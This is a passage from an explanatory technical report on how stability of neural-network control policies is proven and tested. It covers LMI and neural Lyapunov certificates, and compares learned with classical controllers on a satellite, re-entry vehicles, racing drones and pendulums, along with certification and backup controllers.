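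With more neurons, the test can become much more conservative. A network with two identical neurons and output weights of 2 and −1 computes 2 tanh(x) − tanh(x), the same policy as before. But a test that treats the neurons as unrelated must cover cases where one is at its lower limit and the other at its upper limit. For a factor of 1.2, this shrinks the proven region from 5 to at most 1.5. The single-ball test in H-infinity control is conservative for the same reason.

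For a plant with several states, the usual choice is V = xᵀPx, and each neuron gets its own nonnegative multiplier in place of the 3. The proof succeeds if a certain matrix that depends linearly on P and the multipliers is negative definite. This condition is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), so finding a suitable P and multipliers is a convex problem.

### A pendulum and a car

In *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020) apply this method to networks with several layers. They choose a range for the inputs of the first layer and use it to calculate the range of every later neuron, which gives the local sectors. A second LMI ensures that the first layer's inputs stay within the chosen range. The result is an ellipsoid inside the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the plant returns to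 its target.

They tested two policies trained with reinforcement learning, each with two layers of 32 tanh neurons. The first balances a two-state, half-meter pendulum with a torque of at most 0.7 newton-meters. The torque from gravity depends on the sine of the tilt, so they also placed the sine in Δ, with bounds that hold for tilts up to 42 degrees. The certified region lies within that limit, although the motor can hold the pendulum still at tilts up to about 72 degrees.

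The second policy steers a car at 28 m/s, using four states that describe its position and angle relative to the lane. Yin and colleagues added unmodeled dynamics to the steering, with a gain of up to 0.1 at every frequency. Their proof therefore covers a trained neural network controlling any plant in an H-infinity ball. It assumes a straight road, although the training included curves with radii down to 200 meters.

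For the car, adding slope bounds to the sector bounds increased the volume of the certified ellipsoid by about 85 percent. But the slope bounds relate each neuron's values at successive steps, so the analysis needs an extra state for each of the 64 neurons. This increases the number of unknown entries in the matrix P from 10 to more than 2,300.

This kind of analysis doesn't reduce the policy's performance, because it starts after training. But if the solver finds no proof, the policy may still be safe. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (Shah and Cortés, 2025) uses similar inequalities when the neural network is part of the plant's model, and finds the controller by solving LMIs. Its example also has four states.

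In *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*, Zenati, Aouf and colleagues (2023) use IQCs to bound how far the output of a neural control loop can stray from that of a loop with a controller engineers already trust. They test the method on a robot arm and a simulated Apollo lander. Two of the four researchers work at ESA. The approach could suit a space agency that already has a verified classical controller, although the bound is useful only if that controller performs well.

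### Guarantees built into training

Another option is to train only policies that have a stability proof. In a 2021 method by Fangda Gu, He Yin and colleagues, a projection after each training update replaces the new policy with the nearest one that satisfies the LMIs. This requires solving a convex problem repeatedly during training. Shah and Cortés warn that adding such constraints can slow learning and limit what the network can express. In Gu and colleagues' simulations, however, the method needed fewer samples than ordinary policy gradient and reached a higher final reward.

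Also in 2021, Priya Donti and colleagues projected the commands instead of the policy. Their method first uses robust control to compute a Lyapunov function for a stated uncertainty set. A small optimization then replaces each command from the network with the nearest one that makes the function decrease for every plant in the set. The guarantee holds whatever the network has learned, but the computer has to solve an optimization problem at every control step.

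Ian Manchester's group at the University of Sydney developed recurrent equilibrium networks, which avoid projection. These networks have memory, and a formula computes their weights from freely adjustable parameters. Every choice of parameters gives a stable network, and the designer can also limit its gain. Ordinary gradient descent can therefore train the network while keeping it stable and within any gain limit, though a stable network can still make a feedback loop unstable.

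The Youla parameterization, a result from the 1970s, makes the loop stable as well. Suppose the truck has a basic controller u = −0.5x and a model that assumes b = 1. At each step, the computer compares the truck's new speed with the model's prediction and calculates the prediction error e. The policy then adds a correction to the basic command:

u = −0.5x + Q(e)

Q can be any stable system, including a recurrent equilibrium network. If b really is 1, the prediction error depends only on gusts and not on the commands, so the output of Q never returns to its input, and no stable Q can destabilize the truck. For a linear plant, every stabilizing linear controller has an equivalent of this form, so the restriction excludes no good linear design.

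If b is wrong, part of each command ends up in the prediction error, as it does in LQG. For b between 0.6 and 1.4, the small-gain theorem guarantees stability as long as the gain of Q is below about 1.6. This limit is almost exact, because a linear Q with a gain of 1.63 can destabilize the truck at b = 1.4. An engineer can therefore turn a bound on model error into a limit on the network's gain before training starts.

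A related limit is a Lipschitz bound L, which means that any change in a policy's input changes its command by at most L times as much. This limits the effect of a sensor error on the command. A simple way to obtain such a bound is to limit the largest singular value of each layer's weights and multiply the limits, but the result can be very conservative. For the two-neuron network above, the product is about 3.2, although the policy's slope never exceeds 1.

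In 2024 Nicholas Barbara, also in Sydney, and colleagues tested Lipschitz-bounded policies on a pendulum swing-up task and the Atari game Pong. Policies with smaller bounds tolerated noise and deliberate attacks better. Limiting each layer separately caused a severe drop in normal performance, but a less conservative type of layer improved robustness without that loss. These policies can be large enough to process images because no solver has to analyze them. A Lipschitz bound alone doesn't prove stability. In the tanh example, a policy that always outputs zero has a Lipschitz bound of zero, but the error still grows by 20 percent per step.

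The methods that guarantee stability need a model of the plant, and most of their published tests use small simulated plants such as pendulums and cart-poles. Projection requires extra computation for repeated optimization, while recurrent equilibrium networks and Youla parameterizations take roughly as much computation to train as other networks of similar size. How much performance these methods give up depends mainly on the uncertainty set, since a larger set leaves fewer policies to choose from.

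### Neural Lyapunov functions

The LMI methods use a quadratic V, so their certified regions are ellipsoids. A second neural network can represent a V with a more complicated shape, which may fit the true region of attraction much better. The difficulty is proving that this V decreases everywhere in the region.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how a verifier, a program that checks inequalities over a whole box of states, can prove stability using a Lyapunov function V. The engineer picks a box around the target and a level ρ. At every state in the box where V is below ρ, V must fall by a set fraction in the next step, and the next state must still be in the box. If the check succeeds, every run that starts in the box with V below ρ converges to the target.

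The program first searches for a state that violates the condition. If it finds none, it replaces each nonlinear operation with straight lines above and below it, then combines these lines into a bound on the whole expression. If the bound is too loose to show whether the condition holds, the program cuts the box of states in two and tries again on each half. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

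The tanh example shows why splitting the interval helps. With V = x², the verifier mainly has to show that tanh(x) is greater than 0.2x. Between x = 0.5 and x = 4.9, tanh(x) is at least 0.462 and 0.2x is at most 0.98, so these bounds don't prove the inequality. If we split the interval at 2.3, the bounds become 0.462 and 0.460 on the left and 0.9801 and 0.9800 on the right, which proves the inequality on both parts. If the factor 1.2 can be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.3, the verifier has to show that tanh(x) is greater than 0.3x. Three intervals, ending at 1.5, 3 and 3.3, are enough to prove this between x = 0.5 and x = 3.3.

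An interval that starts at zero always fails this simple test, however short it is, because tanh(0) is 0. For a similar reason, verifiers often leave out a small region around the target, so the proof shows only that the state reaches this region.

The number of boxes can grow very quickly with the number of states. Ten intervals per state make 100 boxes for two states and a trillion for twelve. The program cuts only where it needs to, but the cost still rises steeply. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, trained policies together with Lyapunov functions and reported these results:

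| Plant | States | What they established | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six small test problems | 2 | Proof of convergence | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Cart-pole | 4 | Proof of convergence | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor moving in a plane | 6 | Proof that the state stays in one set | 58 hours |
| Full quadrotor | 12 | More than a million simulated runs converged | no proof |

An older solver, dReal, took between two minutes and 11 hours on the two-state problems and returned no result for the cart-pole. These plants are harder to verify because they run in continuous time, so the program has to bound the product of V's gradient and the plant's motion.

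On the full quadrotor, a longer search still found states that violated the Lyapunov condition. The quadrotor would not necessarily crash from those states, since V might rise briefly on a run that later converges. If the million runs were independent draws, we can be 99.9 percent confident that fewer than 0.001 percent of such runs fail. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) likewise uses a million randomly sampled starting states, instead of a proof, to support its controller for a quadrotor under changing disturbances.

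*Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) puts the limit of exact verification at six to twelve states. The 2025 results show that the upper end doesn't apply to every method.

### Training for the verifier

Many of these projects train on counterexamples. A search finds states where V fails to decrease, and further training corrects the two networks there. This worked poorly with randomly initialized networks. On the cart-pole, Li and colleagues could verify none of the policies trained only on counterexamples. When they first trained the networks to estimate the region of attraction, all five runs succeeded.

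Certified training uses the verifier's bounds as the training objective. The bounds change smoothly with the network's weights, so gradient descent can directly improve the worst bound on each box. On a planar quadrotor, certified training produced a policy that took one fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) used a similar approach on a quadrotor with 10 states. They proved contraction, meaning that any two nearby runs approach each other exponentially, as measured by a distance that a neural network learns along with the policy. Training and certification together took less than 10 minutes, excluding compilation time.

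Much of this speed comes from writing the condition in a better form. When a variable appears several times in a formula, simple bounds treat each appearance as independent, as with the two identical neurons in the earlier example. In one test, Harapanahalli and colleagues bounded the same quantity in two algebraically equivalent forms. One gave a range from −5.75 to 1.5, and the other gave a range from −5 to 0, which proves that the quantity is never positive, as contraction requires.

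They also reduced the number of matrices to check from more than 10³⁰ to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The number still doubles with each added state, so a humanoid with 30 joints, which has more than 60 states, would need over 10¹⁸ matrices. The proof is also weaker than a proof of a region of attraction, because it doesn't show that a run stays in the certified region, and some of their test runs left it.

Few of these papers measure how much a certificate requirement reduces performance. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) does so for a planar quadrotor with six states in bounded wind. The certified controller's average control effort was 0.43, about 13 percent more than LQR's 0.38. The wind was very weak and could accelerate the quadrotor by at most 0.003, or about 0.03 percent of gravity if the units are metric.

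### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies only to the stated model, uncertainty set and region of states. In the tanh example, the proof covers every factor from 1.1 to 1.3 but assumes that the command takes effect immediately. With a factor of 1.2, a one-step delay puts the loop on the edge of instability for small errors, and a two-step delay makes those errors grow by about 18 percent per step. An IQC can describe a delay, and a verifier can include one by adding the previous commands to the state, but in both cases the engineer has to know that the delay might exist.

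Every uncertain parameter also adds a dimension to the box the verifier must check. A domain randomization setup with 95 parameters, like the one Peng and colleagues used for a robot arm, has far more dimensions than the verified examples, even before counting the arm's own states. The number of random samples needed to estimate a failure rate to a given accuracy doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

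Contact is hard to verify because forces change abruptly. Suppose a simulated floor pushes back with 100 newtons for every millimeter that a foot sinks into it. A box that leaves the foot's height uncertain by one millimeter can then include both no contact and a force of 100 newtons. The verifier has to split such boxes very finely, and eight contact points give 256 combinations of touching and not touching. Many simulators also compute contact forces by solving an optimization problem at each step, which is hard to express in the simple operations that a verifier can bound. A walking robot never settles at a fixed state, so the proof has to show that it returns to a repeating cycle.

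For policies that use a camera, the main difficulty is stating what to prove. Even a small image of 64 by 64 pixels gives the network 4,096 inputs. A box that lets each pixel vary a little contains mostly images with random noise, and it leaves out the changes that a moved lamp or a new shadow would cause. A realistic set would contain every image the camera could produce in a given state, but nobody has a formula for that set.

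Engineers can leave the images out of the proof by treating the vision system as a sensor with a bounded error. If the policy in the tanh example receives x with an error of up to 1, a similar proof shows that x still settles to within about 1.26 of the target from almost any start below 5. But this requires a bound on the largest error, and tests of vision systems usually report averages. The average error of OpenAI's vision network, for example, doesn't limit how wrong the network could be on a single image.

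## 2019 to 2026: Learned and classical controllers compared on real machines

Because stability proofs so far cover only small models, most evidence about learned policies comes from running them and classical controllers on the same task. The results depend heavily on tuning. Researchers often train a policy for hundreds of millions of steps on the exact test task, then compare it with a classical controller tuned by hand for another purpose.

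### A learned controller on the InnoCube satellite

On October 30, 2025, a neural network turned the small satellite InnoCube to a commanded orientation in orbit. The University of Würzburg, in *World Premiere in Space* (2025), announced this as a world first for AI-based attitude control of a satellite. (Another project, which *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (2025) describes, ran a reinforcement learning controller on a free-flying robot aboard the space station.)

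InnoCube weighs 4.2 kg and turns by changing the speed of three reaction wheels, which makes its body rotate the other way. The network described in *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) receives the pointing error, rotation rate, wheel speeds and magnetic field once per second, and outputs a torque for each wheel. It has three layers of 64 neurons and takes 38 milliseconds to compute a command on the satellite's 40-megahertz processor.

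The team trained the network entirely in simulation and varied these quantities:

- moments of inertia, by up to 15 percent per axis
- the orbit
- sensor noise, 20 percent stronger than in ground tests
- the error in canceling the satellite's own magnetism, up to 25 percent
- the initial rotation, up to 5 degrees per second per axis

An earlier version of the network flew the first maneuver. The satellite's software limited the wheels to about 15 percent of the torque available in training, but this version still brought all three pointing errors below 1 degree in 114 seconds and kept them there for the remaining 276 seconds of the test.

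Djebko and colleagues found that the satellite's wheels behaved in several ways the simulator did not include. A wheel could take up to about 20 seconds to respond after power-up, and near zero speed it sometimes did not respond to commands for several seconds. The measured wheel speed could also jump by more than 150 rpm while the actual speed stayed the same. The final network still reached its 1-degree target, but six identical 120-degree turns took an average of 69 seconds each, compared with 37 in simulation. The simulator therefore predicted the final accuracy much better than the time needed to reach it.

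A permanent delay in the feedback loop is far more dangerous than a wheel that starts late, which mostly postpones the maneuver. The gains of InnoCube's standard controller, for example, imply a delay margin of only about 3 seconds.

That standard controller is a PD controller, which is a PID controller without the integral term. The team ran both controllers through the same two lists of turns and counted how often all three errors stayed below 1 degree for at least 15 seconds:

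| Test | Learned controller | PD controller | Limit at which the PD controller always succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated turns | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 1.8° |
| Varied turns | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2.0° |

The PD controller was a weak baseline for this test. Its designers tuned it by hand for a mission that only required pointing an antenna to within 90 degrees and a reflector to within 17, while the network earned an extra reward in training for errors below 1 degree. Djebko and colleagues therefore present the PD results as a reference rather than a direct performance comparison.

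The PD controller's published gains may explain why it missed the target. Its largest errors were mostly in roll, where its gain is lowest. For a 2-degree roll error, it commands about 14 micronewton-meters of torque, slightly less than the 15 that the simulator lists as the wheels' minimum, so smaller errors may produce no correction. Doubling the gain would roughly halve this dead zone and might have closed much of the gap between the controllers.

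The accuracy figures also depend on the gyroscope. InnoCube has no star tracker, so the team calculated its orientation by adding up measured rotation rates. The reported errors of both controllers therefore exclude any gyroscope drift.

### Atmospheric re-entry in simulation

A stronger baseline appears in Fabisch, Laux and colleagues (2026), *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry*, by researchers from Airbus and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. Their simulated spacecraft descends from 93 to 10 km and slows from 7,378 to about 150 m/s. The baseline is a gain-scheduled PID controller, designed at 21 points along the nominal trajectory. They compared it with three kinds of learned controller:

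- Pure reinforcement learning: a network commands the flaps and thrusters.
- Additive hybrid: the network adds a correction to the PID command.
- Gain-scheduling hybrid: the network multiplies each of 12 PID gains by a factor between about 0.5 and 2.

The learned controllers were first trained on varied trajectories, with the vehicle's dynamics and initial attitude fixed. Under these conditions, pure reinforcement learning had fewer large errors than the PID controller, but it became much less reliable when the initial attitude changed by a few degrees. It tolerated slow flaps better than the PID controller but changes in inertia less well. The gain-scheduling hybrid handled changes in initial attitude almost as reliably as the PID controller, because its network could alter the PID gains only within limits.

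Fabisch and colleagues then randomized the initial attitude and the speed of the flaps, and varied the mass by 20 percent, the moments of inertia by 10 percent, and the direction of the inertia axes by up to 10 degrees. They tested the controllers on 100 randomly drawn vehicles. The ranges in the table cover three training runs.

| Controller | Completed descents | Median error in angle of attack | Angle-of-attack error exceeded 2% of the time | Sideslip error exceeded 2% of the time |
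|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain-scheduled PID | 79% | 0.05° | 2.96° | 0.57° |
| Additive hybrid | 93–94% | 0.05–0.07° | 0.59–0.83° | 0.65–0.85° |
| Pure reinforcement learning | 98–100% | 0.10–0.12° | 0.80–0.86° | 1.76–2.03° |

Randomization fixed most of the earlier failures but increased thruster use and flap movement. Pure reinforcement learning completed the most descents, but its typical error was twice that of the PID controller. The policy that completed all 100 descents could still fail on up to 6.7 percent of such vehicles, the upper bound at 99.9 percent confidence.

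Fabisch and colleagues trained policies with flap bandwidths of 25 to 30 radians per second, because very slow flaps made training difficult, but tested them at bandwidths as low as 12. Surprisingly, the policies still completed nearly every descent. The researchers suspect that the random actions a policy tries during training make it tolerate slow flaps, although they can't guarantee a stable range.

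The PID controller was well designed for the nominal vehicle, but nobody retuned it for the 100 varied ones. Structured H-infinity synthesis on a list of varied plants, which Airbus had already used for satellites, would have let the classical design account for the variations too. The study therefore shows that randomization helps a learned policy, but not that the policy beats the best possible PID controller.

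### Why reinforcement learning won at drone racing

*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared reinforcement learning with two forms of model-predictive control (MPC) on a real racing drone. Trajectory tracking computes the fastest path through the gates in advance, including when the drone should reach each point, and then follows it. Contouring control also follows a planned path but adjusts the timing during the flight. The learned policy has no planned path. At each step, its reward is the distance gained toward the next gate, minus a small penalty for fast rotation. It also loses 10 points for a collision and gains 10 for finishing.

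Song and colleagues designed all three on the same simple drone model. They tested each from 50 starting positions in that simulator, with an added 40-millisecond delay and random changes in thrust and drag, then in a more detailed simulator and on the real drone. The table shows the success rate and average lap time.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
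| Simple simulator | 44%, 4.92 s | 76%, 5.03 s | 100%, 5.14 s |
| Detailed simulator | 0% | 20%, 5.34 s | 100%, 5.26 s |
| Real drone | 0% | 50%, 5.54 s | 85%, 5.35 s |

The zeros make MPC look worse than it is. The fastest trajectory uses all the available thrust, leaving none to correct errors. An earlier team had planned with a lower thrust limit and completed every flight, with a lap time of 6.12 seconds. Contouring control, with expert tuning at the track, had averaged 5.8 seconds per lap. The learned policy's laps took about 8 to 13 percent less time than those of these more cautious versions.

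To find out why, Song and colleagues first trained a policy to follow the fastest trajectory, using the same cost function as MPC. It followed the trajectory less accurately than MPC did, so reinforcement learning was not the better optimizer. Both controllers failed in the detailed simulator. They then trained two policies without domain randomization, one to follow the trajectory and one to make progress toward the gates. In the detailed simulator, only the policy trained to make progress toward the gates got through all of them.

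They conclude that the advantage came from a better objective. A planned trajectory depends on the nominal model, so a controller rewarded for following it has to keep returning to a path that the real drone may be unable to fly. A policy rewarded for progress can take any path through the gate, and the trained policy kept farther from the gate's edges. MPC can't easily optimize this reward because the reward is not convex. In this experiment, the policy coped with the more detailed model without domain randomization, though randomization may add robustness.

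With a more powerful drone, a learned policy completed all 15 laps in five flights and reached 108 km/h. It also flew faster laps than three professional pilots, helped by a motion-capture system that measured the drone's position almost perfectly.

### Giving both controllers the same tuning

Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, argue that earlier drone studies favored reinforcement learning in three ways. Researchers optimized the learned policy for the test's objective but tuned the classical controller by hand. They trained the policy on the test's trajectories but often tuned the classical controller while the drone hovered. They also often gave information about the upcoming trajectory only to the policy.

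Kunapuli and colleagues removed these differences in a simulation. Their classical controller, a geometric controller, used one PD loop to calculate the acceleration needed to correct the drone's position and another to turn the drone so that its thrust produced that acceleration. They automatically optimized its eight gains for the same reward as the policy. After this tuning, the average position error was 0.12 m for the policy and 0.16 m for the geometric controller. The policy corrected large initial errors faster but kept a small permanent error, whereas the geometric controller's error shrank to zero.

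The better controller therefore depends on the task. In a ball-catching test with an arm attached to the drone, the policy caught 65 percent of balls and the geometric controller caught 30 percent when each had 0.79 seconds to make the catch. With 1.99 seconds, both caught at least 97 percent.

Another of their tests measures the effect of missing physics. They prepared both controllers either on a model of the drone as a rigid body only, or on a model that also included motor lag and thrust limits. They then tested all of them with the motor effects included:

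| Model used for training or tuning | Policy's position error | Geometric controller's position error |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid body only | 0.86 m | 0.23 m |
| With motor effects | 0.16 m | 0.18 m |

Leaving the motors out of the simulator made the policy's error five times as large but raised the geometric controller's by only about a quarter. A network has far more freedom than a controller with eight gains to exploit simulated motors that respond instantly. Wrong parameter values mattered much less for this drone, so randomizing them in training helped little. When mass, inertia and thrust varied by up to 20 percent in the test, a policy trained without randomization had an error of 0.124 m, compared with 0.119 m for one trained on the same variations.

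Unequal tuning also distorts comparisons between classical controllers. In *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons*, Dao, Nguyen and Le (2026) gave four such controllers 12 tuning attempts each in simulation, and one moved from last place to first. It stayed first with 48 attempts each, but that lead depended on a wider search range for one gain.

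### Pendulums and legged robots

Few studies compare learned controllers directly with H-infinity controllers. *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (2021) compares reinforcement learning with H-infinity control on a cart-pole where the controller observes one point on the pole, either through a camera or as an exact measurement. The H-infinity controller did worse in almost every setting. It relied on a model fitted to at most 20,000 data points, and its results varied widely. In one setting with depth images, its median reward was 3, but the best quarter of runs scored at least 500. This suggests that the poor results often came from an inaccurate model rather than the H-infinity method itself.

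The policies also had more difficulty as the observed point moved down the pole from a height of 1.0 to 0.7. The limits on linear controllers, which also apply to smooth policies near the upright position, predict this. For a light one-meter stick with its mass at the top, observing a point 0.7 meters up requires a model about 3.4 times as accurate as observing the top does.

For legged robots, the evidence about classical controllers is weaker. *SPiDR*'s trials on a quadruped compared learning methods only with one another. In *SRL* (2026), an MPC baseline for jumping succeeded in 68.0 percent of 1,000 trials with a two-legged robot and 75.2 percent with a four-legged one. The baseline models the robot as a mass on a springy leg, so its failures may come from this simplification as much as from MPC.

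Competitions can reduce the problem of weak baselines because each team has a reason to tune its own method well. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence* (2025) describes a competition in which teams controlled the same type of double pendulum while someone disturbed it with a stick.

### Measuring stability margins without a model

Engineers can measure gain and delay margins directly on a machine. Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019), in *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, use this procedure:

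1. Start the machine near the state where it should stay, such as a pendulum near upright.
2. To test the gain margin, multiply every command by a fixed factor. To test the delay margin, give the policy measurements from a fixed time ago.
3. Run the machine and record whether it stays near that state.
4. Try a larger change after a success and a smaller one after a failure, halving the remaining range each time.

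With 15 possible delays, this search takes four tests. It assumes that a policy that fails at one delay also fails at every longer one. Short tests, like short training episodes, can miss instability that develops slowly. Turchetta and colleagues therefore ran promising controllers for longer in simulation and rejected some that had seemed stable.

The researchers used the measured margins to choose controllers for a pendulum on a rotating arm. For each of three objectives, they trained five controllers in simulation and ran each one five times on the real machine. A run failed if the pendulum tilted more than 20 degrees.

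| Objective in training | Failures, standard pendulum | Failures, 2 grams added |
|---|---|---|
| Performance only | 80% | 100% |
| Performance and delay margin | 32% | 84% |
| Performance and tolerance of lower gain | 0% | 0% |

The reward penalized motor voltage heavily, so the first search may have favored controllers with barely enough gain to hold the pendulum up. Requiring controllers to keep the pendulum up even when their gain is reduced would rule those out.

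Turchetta and colleagues also trained two controllers directly on the machine, one for performance alone and one with a gain margin. With 9 grams added, the performance-only controller failed all five runs and the one with a gain margin failed none. With 5 grams and extra noise added, neither failed, but the controller with a gain margin earned less reward.

These policies had only four adjustable gains. The procedure works equally well for a neural network, since it changes only the network's commands or the timing of its measurements, but such tests on real machines are uncommon. Xie and colleagues measured how much delay and added mass one neural network policy tolerated on the Laikago robot. *Velocity-History-Based Soft Actor-Critic Tackling IROS'24 Competition "AI Olympics with RealAIGym"* (2024) reports a robustness score of 0.905 for a learned double-pendulum policy, against 0.263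 to 0.76 for the baselines. The score combines several tests, including a delay test, on which the policy scored 81 percent.

A margin measured on hardware includes the effects of parts that no simulator models. But it applies to one machine near one operating point, and each search varies only one parameter. A walking robot may also fall each time a test fails.

### Certification of learned controllers

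Software for passenger aircraft normally follows the DO-178C standard, under which engineers trace the code to written requirements and test it against them. This works for the three gains of a PID controller, but the individual weights of a neural network have no known purpose for an engineer to check.

Aviation regulators have begun to write rules for machine learning, but these do not yet cover reinforcement learning well. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. It also assumes that the network stops learning before approval. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on its first proposed AI specifications for aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service. None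 of these documents gives the developer of a learned flight controller a standard set of tests to pass.

Fabisch and colleagues think it is infeasible to prove that their re-entry policy is stable in every state and for every parameter value. They aim instead for statistical evidence within a defined operating range, with a verified PID controller as a backup. Supervisory software would limit the neural network's influence and switch the network off near the edge of that range.

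### Backup controllers

InnoCube used an even simpler backup. Its "Safety Cage", which follows a 2024 European space engineering handbook on machine learning, monitored wheel speeds and rotation rates. If a value exceeded its limit, the software would switch off the active controller and stop commanding the wheels and magnetic coils. The network never triggered this shutdown. Shutting off control is safe for InnoCube because it has solar panels on all four long sides and collects enough power even while tumbling. A re-entry vehicle can't stop steering, so it needs a backup controller that can fly it.

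The supervisor has to switch while the backup can still recover. In the earlier one-neuron example, the plant multiplies the error by 1.2 at each step, and the backup u = −tanh(x) can recover from errors below about 5. An unverified policy with the same command limit of 1 could, in the worst case, push the wrong way and turn an error of x into 1.2x + 1. If the supervisor checks once per step, it must therefore take over as soon as the error exceeds about 3.3. If the plant could multiply the error by as much as 1.3, the backup would recover only from errors below about 3.3, and the supervisor would have to take over at about 1.8.

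This arrangement requires no proof about the learned policy, but the engineer still needs a bound on model error to set the switching limit, and a wider bound leaves the policy less room to operate.

The backup also has to work on the plants that need it. In the re-entry study, the PID controller failed on 21 of the 100 test vehicles, while pure reinforcement learning failed on at most two. Switching to the PID controller on one of those 21 vehicles could turn a successful descent into a failure. The additive hybrid, which always includes the PID command, also failed more often than pure reinforcement learning, and Fabisch and colleagues suspect that the PID controller limited its performance.

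Engineers also have to test how a system switches between controllers. Dao and colleagues simulated a drone whose MPC controller hands over to LQR when its solver finds no acceptable command. When the target changed abruptly, whether the drone completed the run depended partly on how the software limited the LQR commands. When the simulation used computing times recorded on a Raspberry Pi 5, all four MPC versions failed because commands arrived late, even though the solver's answers were numerically acceptable. Limiting the solver to 100 iterations made every command arrive on time.
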